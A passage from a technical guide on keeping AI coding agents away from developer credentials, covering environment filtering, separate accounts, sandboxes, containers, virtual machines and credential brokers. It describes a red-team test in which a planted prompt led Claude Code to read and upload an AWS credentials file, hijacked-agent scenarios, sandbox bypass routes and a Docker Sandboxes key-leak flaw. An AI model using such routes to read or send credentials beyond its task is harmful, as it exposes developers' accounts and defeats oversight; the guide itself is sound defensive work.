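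The last case is a `.env` file, a list of variables that many projects keep in the project folder. A library inside the application reads the file when the program starts, so even if the agent runs the tests in an environment without credentials, the test process will still load the real `DATABASE_URL`. Filtering inherited variables doesn't prevent this, because the secret comes from the file. In principle such files should contain only test credentials, but *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) calls it naive to expect this, because smaller services often have no test mode and imitating them locally takes a lot of time.

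A `.env` file can also affect the harness itself. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* describes a flaw, disclosed by the security company Check Point in December 2025, that let a `.env` file in a cloned repository make Codex load an attacker's configuration. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

### Checking what the agent's commands receive

A scan of variable names shows whether the filter worked. It should print names only, because the output goes to the model and possibly into a log. This command lists every exported variable that is not on the expected list:

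```
bash -c 'compgen -e' | grep -vxE 'HOME|PATH|TERM|LANG|PWD|OLDPWD|SHLVL|_'
```

In the unfiltered example shell, it prints `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID`, `DATABASE_URL`, `GH_TOKEN` and `ORCHID`. After the allowlist is applied, it should print nothing, or only variables that the harness adds. For example, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_EFFORT` for some models, and its sandbox sets `TMPDIR` and several proxy variables. The developer can add these to the list after checking them once.

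Searching for suspicious words instead, as in `env | grep -i token`, has the same gaps as a denylist and also prints the values. Once `GH_TOKEN` was gone, the search would find nothing in the example shell, making it look clean.

Like any probe, the scan must run in the agent's environment, so the agent should run it through its shell tool. Anthropic warns that even commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

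Bernstein's documentation suggests a complementary test with a canary, a fake secret planted to show whether it leaks. The developer sets a made-up `DATABASE_URL` and a second variable, `PROOF_ENV`, then starts an agent and asks it to write the output of `env` to a file. Neither variable should appear in the file. This test works even on a machine that doesn't yet have any real secrets for the filter to remove. But the file will contain the real model key, in a folder that the agent may later commit to Git, so it's safer to have the agent write only the variable names.

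Checking variable names is not enough to rule out exposed credentials. `AWS_PROFILE`, for example, contains no secret but selects a login stored in a file, and a clean scan of the environment doesn't show whether the agent can read that file.

### What a clean environment leaves within reach

These filters only prevent processes from inheriting credentials. Processes that run under the same account can generally read one another's environments, so the agent may still be able to get a filtered key from the harness or another terminal window. On Linux, Claude Code's scrub setting partly prevents this by hiding other processes from the agent's shell commands, which also stops `ps` and `kill` from working on anything outside the session's own commands. This protection doesn't cover hooks or MCP servers, and it isn't available on macOS.

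Credentials stored in files are a bigger gap. The GitHub CLI, which supplied the token in the examples above, keeps its own copy, and an agent running as the developer can retrieve it the same way, by running `gh auth token`.

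## Credentials in files and logged-in tools: separate accounts, sandboxes and virtual machines

Like the GitHub CLI, most developer tools store logins in a file or keychain, so filtering the environment doesn't remove them. To meet the privilege floor's third condition, a developer has to log out of these tools or isolate the agent from the stored logins.

### Where the credentials are

| Place | Typical location | What it opens |
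| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud profiles | `~/.aws`, `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.azure`, `~/.kube` | Servers, storage, databases |
| SSH keys | `~/.ssh`, and the socket of a running SSH agent | Other machines, Git hosting |
| Logged-in command-line tools | `~/.config/gh`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.docker/config.json`, `~/.netrc` | Repositories, package and image registries |
| Keychains | macOS Keychain; GNOME Keyring or KWallet on Linux | Whatever the developer has saved there |
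| Browser profiles | Folders under `~/.config`, `~/.mozilla` or `~/Library` | Every site where the developer is signed in |
| Shell history | `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history` | Any service whose password somebody typed in a command |
| Agents' own files | `~/.claude`, `~/.codex` | The model service, and any secret that appeared in an earlier session |

The agents' own files are the easiest to forget. If an agent prints an API key while debugging a failed login, the key may go into the session's log, where an agent in a later session can read it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses and found that several keep such logs. Codex also extracts "memories" from old sessions to use in new ones. It removes secrets first, but it can only remove those it recognises, so this probably has the same gaps as a denylist of variable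 names.

A developer can delete some of these credentials, such as cloud profiles from finished projects and logins to tools nobody uses. This has no downside and helps whichever boundary the developer chooses. The rest have to stay because the developer still needs them.

### Why file permissions don't help on a shared account

File permissions keep other accounts from reading a private SSH key, but an agent that shares the developer's account runs commands as the key's owner and can read it. Removing the owner's read permission doesn't protect the key for long, since the agent can restore it.

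Encryption protects a credential only while it is locked. Someone who copies a passphrase-protected SSH key can't use it without the passphrase, but once the developer unlocks the key, the SSH agent will sign with it for any process that can open its socket. A Mac's keychain may prompt before a new program reads an entry, but it doesn't prompt again for a program the developer has already approved, and the coding agent can run that program. In these cases the coding agent can use the credential without reading the secret itself, for example by running `git push`.

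In a February 2026 test described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, only the model's judgment protected a credentials file. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that asked it, among ordinary setup steps, to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher wrote the prompt to succeed, so this rate doesn't apply to everyday work. But better training seems unlikely to fix the problem, because the request came from the user, and users may have good reasons to make such requests. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can stop this attack, by blocking the upload and keeping the folder out of Claude's reach.

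Four boundaries can keep the folder out of the agent's reach. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are a separate account, a sandbox around each command, a container and a virtual machine. Configuration can change this order, since a separate account with a closed home directory hides more credentials than a carelessly configured sandbox.

### A separate account for the agent

If the agent has its own account, the ordinary permission checks start to work in the developer's favour. On Linux, the setup for a developer called `dev` could be:

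```
chmod 700 /home/dev
sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent
sudo groupadd work
sudo usermod -aG work dev
sudo usermod -aG work agent
sudo install -d -o dev -g work -m 2770 /srv/work
sudo setfacl -d -m g:work:rwX /srv/work
```

The first line closes the developer's home directory to every other account. The last two create a project folder that both accounts can write to. The leading 2 in the folder's mode is the setgid bit, which makes new files belong to the folder's group. The `setfacl` line lets that group change the new files. The developer then logs in again to pick up the new group and starts the agent from `sudo -i -u agent`, which gives it a fresh environment.

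Macs need the `chmod` line too. Ordinary Mac accounts all belong to the group `staff`, so the agent's account can read any home directory that `staff` can read.

A separate account hides the credentials in the table of credential locations that are stored in the developer's home directory. It also closes a gap that environment filters leave, because an ordinary account can't read the environments of another account's processes. The whole harness runs under the new account, so the restriction covers its file tools and helper programs as well as its shell commands.

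The agent will need a few credentials of its own, such as a login for the model service and perhaps a key to one repository. The developer should document these as exceptions to the baseline, but they give far less access than the developer's own logins, and the developer can revoke them without affecting anything else.

A separate account doesn't restrict the agent's network access. The agent can still read files that are open to every user and use any service on the machine that doesn't require a password, often including a local database. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026), which compares ways to isolate agents on Linux, notes that unrestricted `sudo` defeats the separation between accounts.

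The shared folder is a bigger problem, because if the agent changes a build script and the developer runs it, the script runs with all the developer's credentials. This applies to any separate account, sandbox or virtual machine that shares a writable project folder with the developer. It's safer to give the agent its own copy of the repository and exchange work through Git. Fetching the agent's commits doesn't copy hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) or Git settings, and the developer can read the changes before running anything.

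Using a separate account adds a moderate amount of daily work. The agent can't see language tools that the developer installed in their own home directory, so someone has to install them again. An administrator has to install system packages. A separate account suits terminal agents best, because an agent built into a code editor normally runs under the editor's account. For terminal agents, it is probably the most worthwhile of the four options, because it needs no special software and works with any harness.

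### A sandbox around each command

A per-command sandbox confines the shell commands the harness starts, but not the harness itself. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt on macOS.

Bubblewrap starts each command in its own mount namespace, a private view of the file system that contains only selected folders. If `~/.aws` is not among them, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` fails with "No such file or directory". With Seatbelt, the kernel checks the command's system calls against a profile that Claude Code generates, and the same command typically fails with "Operation not permitted". Apache points out this difference, which helps when diagnosing a failed command.

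The sandbox also restricts network access. Commands can connect only to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list is empty by default.

Turning the sandbox on doesn't hide credentials. It is off by default, and even when it is on, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the developer changes the settings. Anthropic documents this clearly, but a developer who turns on something called a sandbox could easily assume otherwise. The following settings hide the home directory from commands and make an exception for the project:

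```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.config/gh/**)"]
  }
}
```

These settings belong in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, because `.` refers to the project folder only in that file. Tools installed in the home directory need further `allowRead` entries.

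### The second rule for file tools

The `permissions` block in those settings is necessary because the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's Read, Edit and Write tools run inside the harness with the developer's full rights, so they can open a file that the sandbox hides from `cat`. Apache concludes that a secure setup needs both a sandbox rule and a permission rule for each protected path.

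Claude Code applies Read deny rules to the sandbox too, but a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings doesn't restrict the Read tool. A developer who wants to protect one folder should therefore start with a Read deny rule. These rules block only what they list, so they don't protect the folder of any tool that nobody remembered to include.

Apache's complete setup has four layers:

| Layer | What it stops |
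| --- | --- |
| Clean environment (the `claude-iso` wrapper) | Inherited credentials |
| File-system sandbox | Shell commands that read outside the project |
| Tool permissions | The harness's own tools reading credential files, and some shell commands |
| Forced confirmation | Actions that other people can see, such as `git push`, without a person's approval |

The tool permissions include rules that block commands by name, such as `curl` and `aws`. Apache calls these rules "advisory" because a text pattern can't match every way of writing a command. It relies instead on the list of allowed domains, which applies to every sandboxed program whatever its name. A rule about the Read tool is more dependable because the tool receives a file path, which the harness can check directly.

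Apache also runs the GitHub CLI outside the sandbox so that the tool can access its login. The agent can't read the token file, but it can still use the CLI, and only confirmation prompts limit what it does on GitHub. By the standard of the privilege floor, the session still has a usable credential despite the layers. This may be a sensible exception for a project whose agents handle GitHub issues all day.

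According to Anthropic, hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the Claude Code sandbox and keep the developer's full access. MCP servers that a developer has set up for their whole account are available in every project, and Apache recommends reviewing these every three months and removing unused ones.

Commands can also leave the sandbox by design. When a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, and a permission rule that already allows the command also approves the rerun. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes this option, and a repository can't override the setting if it is in the developer's user settings. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without any sandbox unless `failIfUnavailable` is true.

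A developer can run the whole harness inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the separate package on which the built-in sandbox is based, so that file tools, hooks and MCP servers are all behind the same boundary. Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta research preview. The harness also needs write access to its own settings folder, so the developer has to protect the files there that could start programs outside the sandbox in a later session.

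Researchers have found flaws in several agents' sandboxes and in the software around them, so a developer who relies on a sandbox should install updates promptly.

### What a sandbox does to the working day

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. A large fall would be expected, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval and the developer sees a prompt mainly when a command needs access outside it. However, Anthropic makes the product and does not describe how it measured the reduction. The figure also covers only prompts, so it does not show whether sandboxing reduced incidents.

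Anthropic also reports in its 2026 article that users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands an agent proposes may deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. Experienced users approved automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to monitoring the agent's overall direction, which doesn't work when the agent runs unattended.

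A sandbox can also stop development tools from working. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the proxy and can't connect, even to an allowed host. On a Mac, Git can't reach a remote repository over SSH, and some command-line tools written in Go, including GitHub's, may reject valid security certificates. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't directly reach a database server already running on the same machine.

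The usual fix is to list a tool in `excludedCommands`, but each entry gives that tool the developer's full access again. An exclusion for `docker compose` is especially broad because Claude can edit the project's Compose file and then run it outside the sandbox. A developer with five or six such exclusions should consider a container or a virtual machine instead.

### Which harnesses include isolation

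Barbaste and colleagues compared harness versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, where they had source code from March.

| Harness | Isolation |
| --- | --- |
| Codex, Gemini CLI | Operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | Optional operating-system sandbox |
| OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent | Can run commands in a container |
| Hermes | No sandbox of its own; can hand commands to one of six other environments |
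| Mistral Vibe | None, apart from an optional second working copy of the repository |
| Aider, Pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw | None |

Program size doesn't explain the differences. Hermes is one of the largest programs in the study and has no operating-system sandbox. OpenCode is also large, and its developers focused on analysing commands before they run.

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's default sandbox settings partly support this argument, because they restrict writing but leave credentials readable. But the risk of misunderstanding is a reason to explain a sandbox's limits or to put a complete boundary around the program. Pi users who don't set up such a boundary have no protection.

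A harness in the first row of the table can still expose credentials. On Linux, according to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex gives a sandboxed command read-only access to the whole file system and write access to selected folders. With the network off, the command can't send a key anywhere itself, but it can print the key, and the output then goes to the model and into the session's log. A developer should therefore test what commands can read, whatever the product's description promises.

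### A sandbox that hides the home directory by default

Sandlock, a Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, lets a command read only the folders that its policy names, so it blocks `~/.ssh` by default.

Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that can be settled before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read and which network ports it may use. The kernel enforces these with almost no delay. Other rules depend on what the program does while running, such as the address it connects to or the web page it requests. For these, the kernel pauses the program and passes the operation to a supervisor process, which allows it, refuses it or carries it out on the program's behalf. The supervisor refuses any operation it can't decide on safely.

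The supervisor can also capture a command's changes to files so the developer can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. A task can run in stages with different rights. One stage might read private data without a network connection and pass its result to another that has a connection but can't open the data folder. This limits what a planted instruction can achieve in either stage, although a compromised first stage can still put private data into what it passes on.

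The sandbox added little delay in tests. Besides the 5 milliseconds at the start of each command, Wang and Zheng found no measurable slowdown in a database benchmark. The typical round trip for network messages that pass through the supervisor rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to a web request that takes a tenth of a second. In all ten of their policy checks, the sandbox allowed or refused what it should. These are preliminary tests that the developers ran themselves on one workstation, and ten checks can't rule out a way around the policy.

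Sandlock can confine each command, or the harness can make a call at startup to confine itself. The second method also covers file tools, but it enforces only the fixed rules. For hostile code from many users, Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a small virtual machine.

### A container that holds only the repository

A container gives the whole harness its own file system. The developer builds an image with the project's tools, adds the repository, and starts the agent inside:

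```
docker run --rm -it --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  -v "$PWD":/work -w /work agent-image claude
```

The `-v` option makes the current folder available as `/work`, and nothing else from the developer's machine is visible in the container. The second line removes the container's capabilities and sets the `no_new_privs` flag. Docker's daemon starts the container, but the agent can't send commands to the daemon because the daemon's socket isn't in the container.

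Unlike a per-command sandbox, the container doesn't need a second rule for file tools or a list of folders to hide. It contains no credentials unless somebody adds them, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

People mount host files into a container for convenience. Mounting `~/.claude` saves a login but exposes the logs of every earlier session, so it is better to give the container its own storage and log in once. Mounting Docker's socket gives the agent control of the host. Code editors can also add credentials without being asked. VS Code, for example, can share the developer's Git login and SSH agent with a development container, so the developer should check from inside the container which credentials are available.

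The agent can also read secrets in the repository, such as a `.env` file, a password in a Git remote's URL or a key in an old commit, because the repository is inside the boundary. Apache acknowledges that none of its own layers can prevent a leak once the agent has read a secret in the project. The only remedy is to remove such secrets from the folder.

Containers have open network access by default. Anthropic publishes an example development container with a firewall that blocks every destination not on an allowlist, and considers this setup sufficient for unattended runs without permission prompts. Because a container shares the host's kernel, a kernel flaw could let code escape to the host, though Docker Desktop reduces this risk on a Mac by running containers inside a virtual machine.

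Most of the daily work is maintaining the image. When the project needs a new system package, someone has to add it to the image and rebuild. Tests that start their own containers need access to a Docker daemon. The startup delay that Wang and Zheng criticize in containers matters little here, because the developer starts one container per session and the agent runs all its commands inside it.

### A virtual machine with its own kernel

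A virtual machine suits work that needs system packages, drivers or Docker, because root inside it gives the agent no rights on the host.

Nagashima describes KVM-Agent, an open-source tool that sets up such machines on Ubuntu with KVM, the virtualization built into the Linux kernel. It creates an Ubuntu system with a desktop and several coding agents, and gives the agent passwordless sudo there. The host keeps control of the virtual machine and holds a separate SSH key for recovery. KVM-Agent shares no host folders, Docker sockets or physical devices with the guest, and it turns off SSH-agent forwarding. Each project should have its own virtual machine, though the tool doesn't enforce this.

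The design assumes that an attacker may take over the guest completely, so account passwords, recovery codes and administrative browser sessions stay on the host. To log the guest in to a service, the developer approves the login in the host's browser, and the guest receives only a token. An attacker with root in the guest can steal that token, so it should give access to only one project's repositories and expire soon. Deleting the virtual machine doesn't revoke a stolen token, so the developer has to do that separately.

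KVM-Agent's firewall blocks access to other devices on the local network, but it runs inside the guest, where an agent with root can turn it off. Internet access is open by default. The guest and the host share a clipboard, which Nagashima keeps for copying login addresses, so a password that the developer copies on the host may be readable in the guest. A stricter setup would enforce network rules on the host and turn off the shared clipboard.

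Nagashima didn't measure KVM-Agent's performance or test its security. He cites two studies of KVM in general. In one, compiling the Linux kernel ran at 95.9 per cent of normal speed, and the other found an overhead of 6 per cent on scientific computing. Those figures suggest that KVM slows programs only slightly, but they don't cover memory, disk space or setup time, which are more likely to put people off. Nagashima's report that his small research group found the work manageable in four projects is encouraging, though he built the tool.

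Anthropic ran into some of the practical problems of virtual machines with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine while the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside it. A developer on a company laptop will probably face the same objection, so it makes sense to ask the security team first.

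Even a strong boundary can't protect data that the agent may both read and send. A report to Anthropic showed that files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own API, which Cowork has to reach to work. Anthropic has since fixed this, and now thinks of allowing a domain as allowing everything that someone can do through it. A developer who allows `github.com` should likewise assume that the agent can publish there.

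A spare computer isolates the agent even better than a virtual machine, because there is no hypervisor to escape from. It has the same weaknesses with the network and any credentials stored on it.

### Choosing a boundary

The right boundary depends mainly on whether somebody is watching the agent, whether the agent needs root, and how far the developer trusts the code. Boundaries also combine well. A separate account hides credentials but leaves the network open, so adding a per-command sandbox that allows only a short list of domains covers much of what the account misses. If the task needs a hidden credential, having a broker use it on the agent's behalf is better than copying it inside the boundary.

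| Situation | Boundary | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted project, developer at the keyboard | Per-command sandbox that hides the home directory | Read rules for file tools; the list of excluded commands |
| Daily terminal work on a machine with many logins | Separate account, ideally with a sandbox for the network | Home directory closed; scripts the agent has changed |
| Harness without isolation, such as Aider or Pi | Separate account or container | Which credentials the new account or container holds |
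| Unattended runs without permission prompts | Container with a firewall, or a virtual machine | Secrets in the repository; allowed domains |
| Work that needs root, Docker or drivers | Virtual machine | No shared folders with write access |
| Unfamiliar or suspicious code | Virtual machine, deleted afterwards | No valuable tokens inside; revoke any that were |

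## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

An agent without credentials cannot push code, install a company's private packages or query a test database that needs a password. This is a serious objection to the privilege floor's third condition. For most of these jobs, though, the service only needs a valid credential attached to the request, and a process outside the session can attach it.

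Access to a credential usually combines three things. An agent *holds* the credential if it can read or copy it. It can *use* the credential if it can get a request made with it. The credential *permits* whatever the service will do in response to that request.

Suppose a developer has a GitHub token with write access to 40 repositories. An agent with the token in its environment can read it and change all 40. If an outside process attaches the token to the agent's requests instead, the agent can't read it but can still change all 40. A token for one repository would limit the agent to that repository, wherever the developer keeps the token.

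The privilege floor only keeps the agent from holding the credential. That is worth doing because anyone who copies a token can use it from their own computer long after the session has ended. But how the agent uses the credential and what the credential permits need separate limits.

| Arrangement | Can the agent copy the secret? | Can it act on the service? | When does a hijacker's access end? |
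| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lived token in the environment | Yes | Yes | When somebody revokes the token |
| The same token behind a broker | No | Yes | Normally when the session ends |
| SSH key in a forwarded SSH agent | No | Yes | Normally when the session ends |
| One-hour, read-only token in the environment | Yes | It can only read | Within an hour |

### How a credential broker works

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines on the developer's own computer, has a credential broker built in. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, it works roughly as follows when an agent opens a pull request on GitHub:

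1. Before the session, the developer stores a GitHub token on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. Programs in the sandbox see only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
2. A program in the sandbox sends an HTTPS request to `api.github.com` without the real token.
3. The request goes to a proxy on the host, outside the virtual machine.
4. The proxy checks whether the network policy allows the destination and whether the GitHub token may go there.
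5. If so, the proxy writes the real token into the request's authentication header and forwards the request.
6. GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy.

HTTPS normally prevents anything between the program and GitHub from changing a request, so the proxy has to decrypt the request before changing it. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes how Cloudflare's hosted sandboxes do this. Each sandbox has its own certificate authority, which programs inside the sandbox trust, and the authority's private key stays outside the sandbox. The proxy can then present itself to the program as GitHub and open a separate encrypted connection to the real GitHub.

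Some brokers substitute the real key for a placeholder instead of adding a header. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* describes a version in which each key works with only one hostname. Docker offers the same method for services it doesn't support directly, such as GitHub's registry for private npm packages:

```
sbx secret set-custom --env NODE_AUTH_TOKEN \
  --host npm.pkg.github.com --sandbox orders
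```

The command prompts for the token and prints a placeholder, which the developer puts in the sandbox's `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN` variable. The project's `.npmrc` file refers to that variable. When npm sends the placeholder to the registry, the proxy replaces it with the token.

Docker's example fetches the value with `gh auth token`, which returns the GitHub CLI's login token. That token can usually access every repository the developer can, so a separate token that can only read packages is better. The `--sandbox` option is also worth using, because without it Docker makes the secret available to every sandbox.

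An agent may not need a credential for private packages during its session. A Docker kit, a package that configures an agent for the sandbox, can request a credential for the installation phase only. The proxy then stops adding the credential to requests before the agent starts, unless another credential for the session uses the same domain. The agent can use the installed packages, which is enough for many tasks, but can't fetch more.

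A broker for web requests doesn't work with every service. Most databases use their own protocols, so the broker can't add the password. AWS requires a signature calculated from each request and a secret key, and a broker that only fills in a header can't produce one. For these services, it is usually simpler to give the agent a credential with limited permissions directly and document the exception.

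The broker also has to be out of the agent's reach. If it runs under the agent's account, the agent may be able to read its stored secrets or memory. Docker also warns about the helper programs that the proxy can run on the host to get a secret. The developer must keep such a program, and any files it loads, out of folders the sandbox can write to, so that the agent can't change them.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

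If a planted instruction takes over the agent, the broker will attach the token to harmful requests as well as useful ones. With the token for 40 repositories, the agent could push malicious code to any of them, delete branches, or copy private code to a public page. GitHub would record these actions under the developer's account.

The agent may also be able to turn temporary use of a token into lasting access. If the token permits managing keys, the agent can add an attacker's SSH key to the account, and that key will work without the broker. A token behind a broker therefore shouldn't permit creating keys, tokens or users.

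Services sometimes repeat a secret in a reply, for example in an error message that includes the request's headers. For secrets a developer has added with `set-custom`, Docker's proxy masks the secret in replies, both in its original form and in several common encodings. Docker acknowledges that this can't catch every transformation.

A broker must also control credentials that the agent supplies. *Docker Sandboxes* on stack.watch lists a flaw from October 2026 in which the proxy could forward a credential from the agent along with the developer's. The service might then treat the request as coming from an attacker's account, which would let the attacker read the data in it. Hiding the developer's key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need it.

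Some brokers can restrict individual requests. Cloudflare's broker runs a short program for each request, so a developer could presumably write one that allows only read requests, or only requests for one repository. This can work well for a simple API, but for a large one the developer has to work out which requests are dangerous and update the program as the service adds more, so a narrower token is usually easier to get right.

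### The SSH agent signs without revealing the key

Developers often push code over SSH, and the SSH agent already works like a broker for keys. To log in, the client needs a signature, made with the private key, on data tied to that connection. It sends the data through a socket to the SSH agent, which signs it and returns the signature but never the key.

Docker Sandboxes forwards this socket by default, although kits in its newest format must request it. Code inside can then push to any repository that accepts one of the loaded keys. In an August 2026 post, covered in @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, Docker explains that code in the sandbox can use a key while it is running but can't copy the key. The network policy limits where the code can use the key, since SSH connections need a rule that names the address and port.

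A rule for GitHub's address doesn't distinguish between repositories, so it helps to limit the key itself. GitHub lets a developer attach a *deploy key* to a single repository, with or without write access. The developer can load it into a separate SSH agent and start the sandbox from the same terminal:

```
ssh-agent -a "$HOME/.ssh/project.sock"
export SSH_AUTH_SOCK="$HOME/.ssh/project.sock"
ssh-add -t 1h ~/.ssh/orders_deploy
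sbx run claude
```

The sandbox gets this socket instead of the usual one. The `-t 1h` option removes the key from the SSH agent after an hour, and `ssh-add -l` shows which keys are loaded. If Docker's settings contain a fixed socket path, the developer has to change that too.

Some developers also sign commits with an SSH key to show that they wrote them. If that key is in the forwarded SSH agent, a hijacked coding agent can sign its own commits as the developer, and a reviewer who trusts the signature may check them less carefully. Keeping the personal key out of the project's SSH agent prevents this.

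### The GitHub tool outside the sandbox

The setup that Apache documented in May 2026 let sandboxed commands read the GitHub CLI's token file, presumably so that the CLI could log in. But a sandbox rule about a file applies to every command in the sandbox, so any script the agent ran could also read the token. The agent could therefore read the credential as well as use it.

In the later version, Apache runs the CLI outside the sandbox, so a malicious package script in the sandbox can no longer copy the token.

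After the change, the agent can still use the token for almost everything it could before. Commands run outside the sandbox bypass its network filter, which wouldn't help much anyway because it allows connections to GitHub. The remaining safeguard is the confirmation prompts, which also cover commands that add SSH keys, but Apache acknowledges that they won't stop a determined attacker. Logging the CLI in with a token for one repository would limit the damage if a harmful command got past the prompts.

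### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker protects a key only if it checks where the key is going, and for several versions Docker's failed to do this properly. When a developer approved a third-party kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, its proxy checked whether the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI, but not whether the destination was one of those domains. A malicious update to the kit could therefore have the real key sent to an attacker's server without a new approval prompt, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which draws on a BleepingComputer report.

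Peyton Kennedy of the application security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. Version 0.43.0 introduced it, and it affected 13 services, including Anthropic, GitHub, Google and OpenAI. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The demonstration used a test credential, and according to PCQuest, the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The virtual machine worked as intended, and the agent did not need to read the key, but the proxy meant to protect the key would have leaked it. The proxy was another confused deputy, because it had the developer's authority to send the key while the kit's author could choose the destination. An approval therefore has to cover a particular key and destination together, and the broker has to check each request against a record that the kit can't change.

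Docker keeps that record in `~/.config/sbx/credentials.yaml` on Linux and macOS:

```
bindings:
  github:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.github.com, github.com]
```

Since version 0.55.0, the proxy has had to follow this list when it adds the key. It keeps a separate list for OAuth logins, where the developer signs in instead of supplying a key, and treats an entry with no approved domain as missing. NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3* reproduces notes for an earlier pre-release with a similar check. With a particular setting on, Docker dropped credentials for unapproved domains when it created a sandbox. That check is not enough if the destination can change afterwards.

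The proxy logged only that it had allowed the connection, not that it had added a key, so a developer can't use the log to rule out a leak. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should replace the keys the kit could use, especially if it was updated after they approved it.

A broker also concentrates risk, since one faulty check affected 13 services. The site stack.watch lists 12 other flaws in Docker Sandboxes in 2026, two of them in how the proxy handled credentials. Leaving the keys in the agent's environment would still be worse, because any script could read them without exploiting a flaw. But a developer shouldn't give a broker an administrator's key on the assumption that the key can never leak.

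### Limiting what the credential permits

For GitHub, the most useful limit is usually a fine-grained personal access token. The developer selects the repositories, the permissions and an expiry date. An agent that prepares pull requests needs permission to push code and open pull requests in one repository, but not to change settings or manage keys. The agent can still use the token to push to any unprotected branch, so the developer should also require a person to review changes before they reach the main branch.

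Hiding a credential from an agent may do little to limit the agent if the broker passes on all of the developer's permissions. LangChain offers two modes for code in its hosted sandboxes that calls LangChain's own API. `INHERIT` passes on the caller's current permissions, as far as they can be delegated, and `EXPLICIT` passes on only those the developer lists. Neither mode puts a key in the sandbox, but `INHERIT` has much the same convenience and risk as running an agent under the developer's account.

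In Amazon's cloud, the equivalent is a role, an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Docker describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, got an engineer's full permissions because it had no narrower role of its own. Suppose an agent needs to read sample orders from one folder of a storage bucket. The developer can create a role called `agent-orders-read` with this policy:

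```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-test-data/orders/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-test-data",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "orders/*" } }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the role read files in the `orders` folder, and the second lets it list them. Amazon refuses anything that no policy allows, so this policy doesn't let the role write a file, open another folder or create a server. A separate trust policy determines who may take on the role. The developer then requests a temporary credential from a terminal outside the session:

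```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-orders-read \
  --role-session-name agent --duration-seconds 3600
```

The reply contains a key that expires after an hour. The developer passes the key to the agent, which can then list `s3://example-test-data/orders/` but should get an error if it tries to list all buckets or upload a file. These failures are worth testing because the bucket may have its own policy that gives the role more access.

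The agent holds this credential, so it is an exception to the minimum standard. It is still much safer than an administrator's key behind a broker. Someone who stole it could read sample orders for up to an hour, whereas an agent that misused the administrator's key could delete the company's backups without seeing the key. If the folder contains real customers' orders, read-only access is enough for a serious leak, so the developer should replace them with sample data before giving the agent access.

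For a database, the developer can likewise create a user that can only read the tables the tests use, and give the agent that user's password. If the tests have to write to the database, the user should exist only on a test server that the developer can rebuild.

### How much short lifetimes and spending caps help

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 container images and published the images on public registries. In the first round, the median time before somebody used an Amazon key was 51 seconds, and 93 per cent were used within five minutes.

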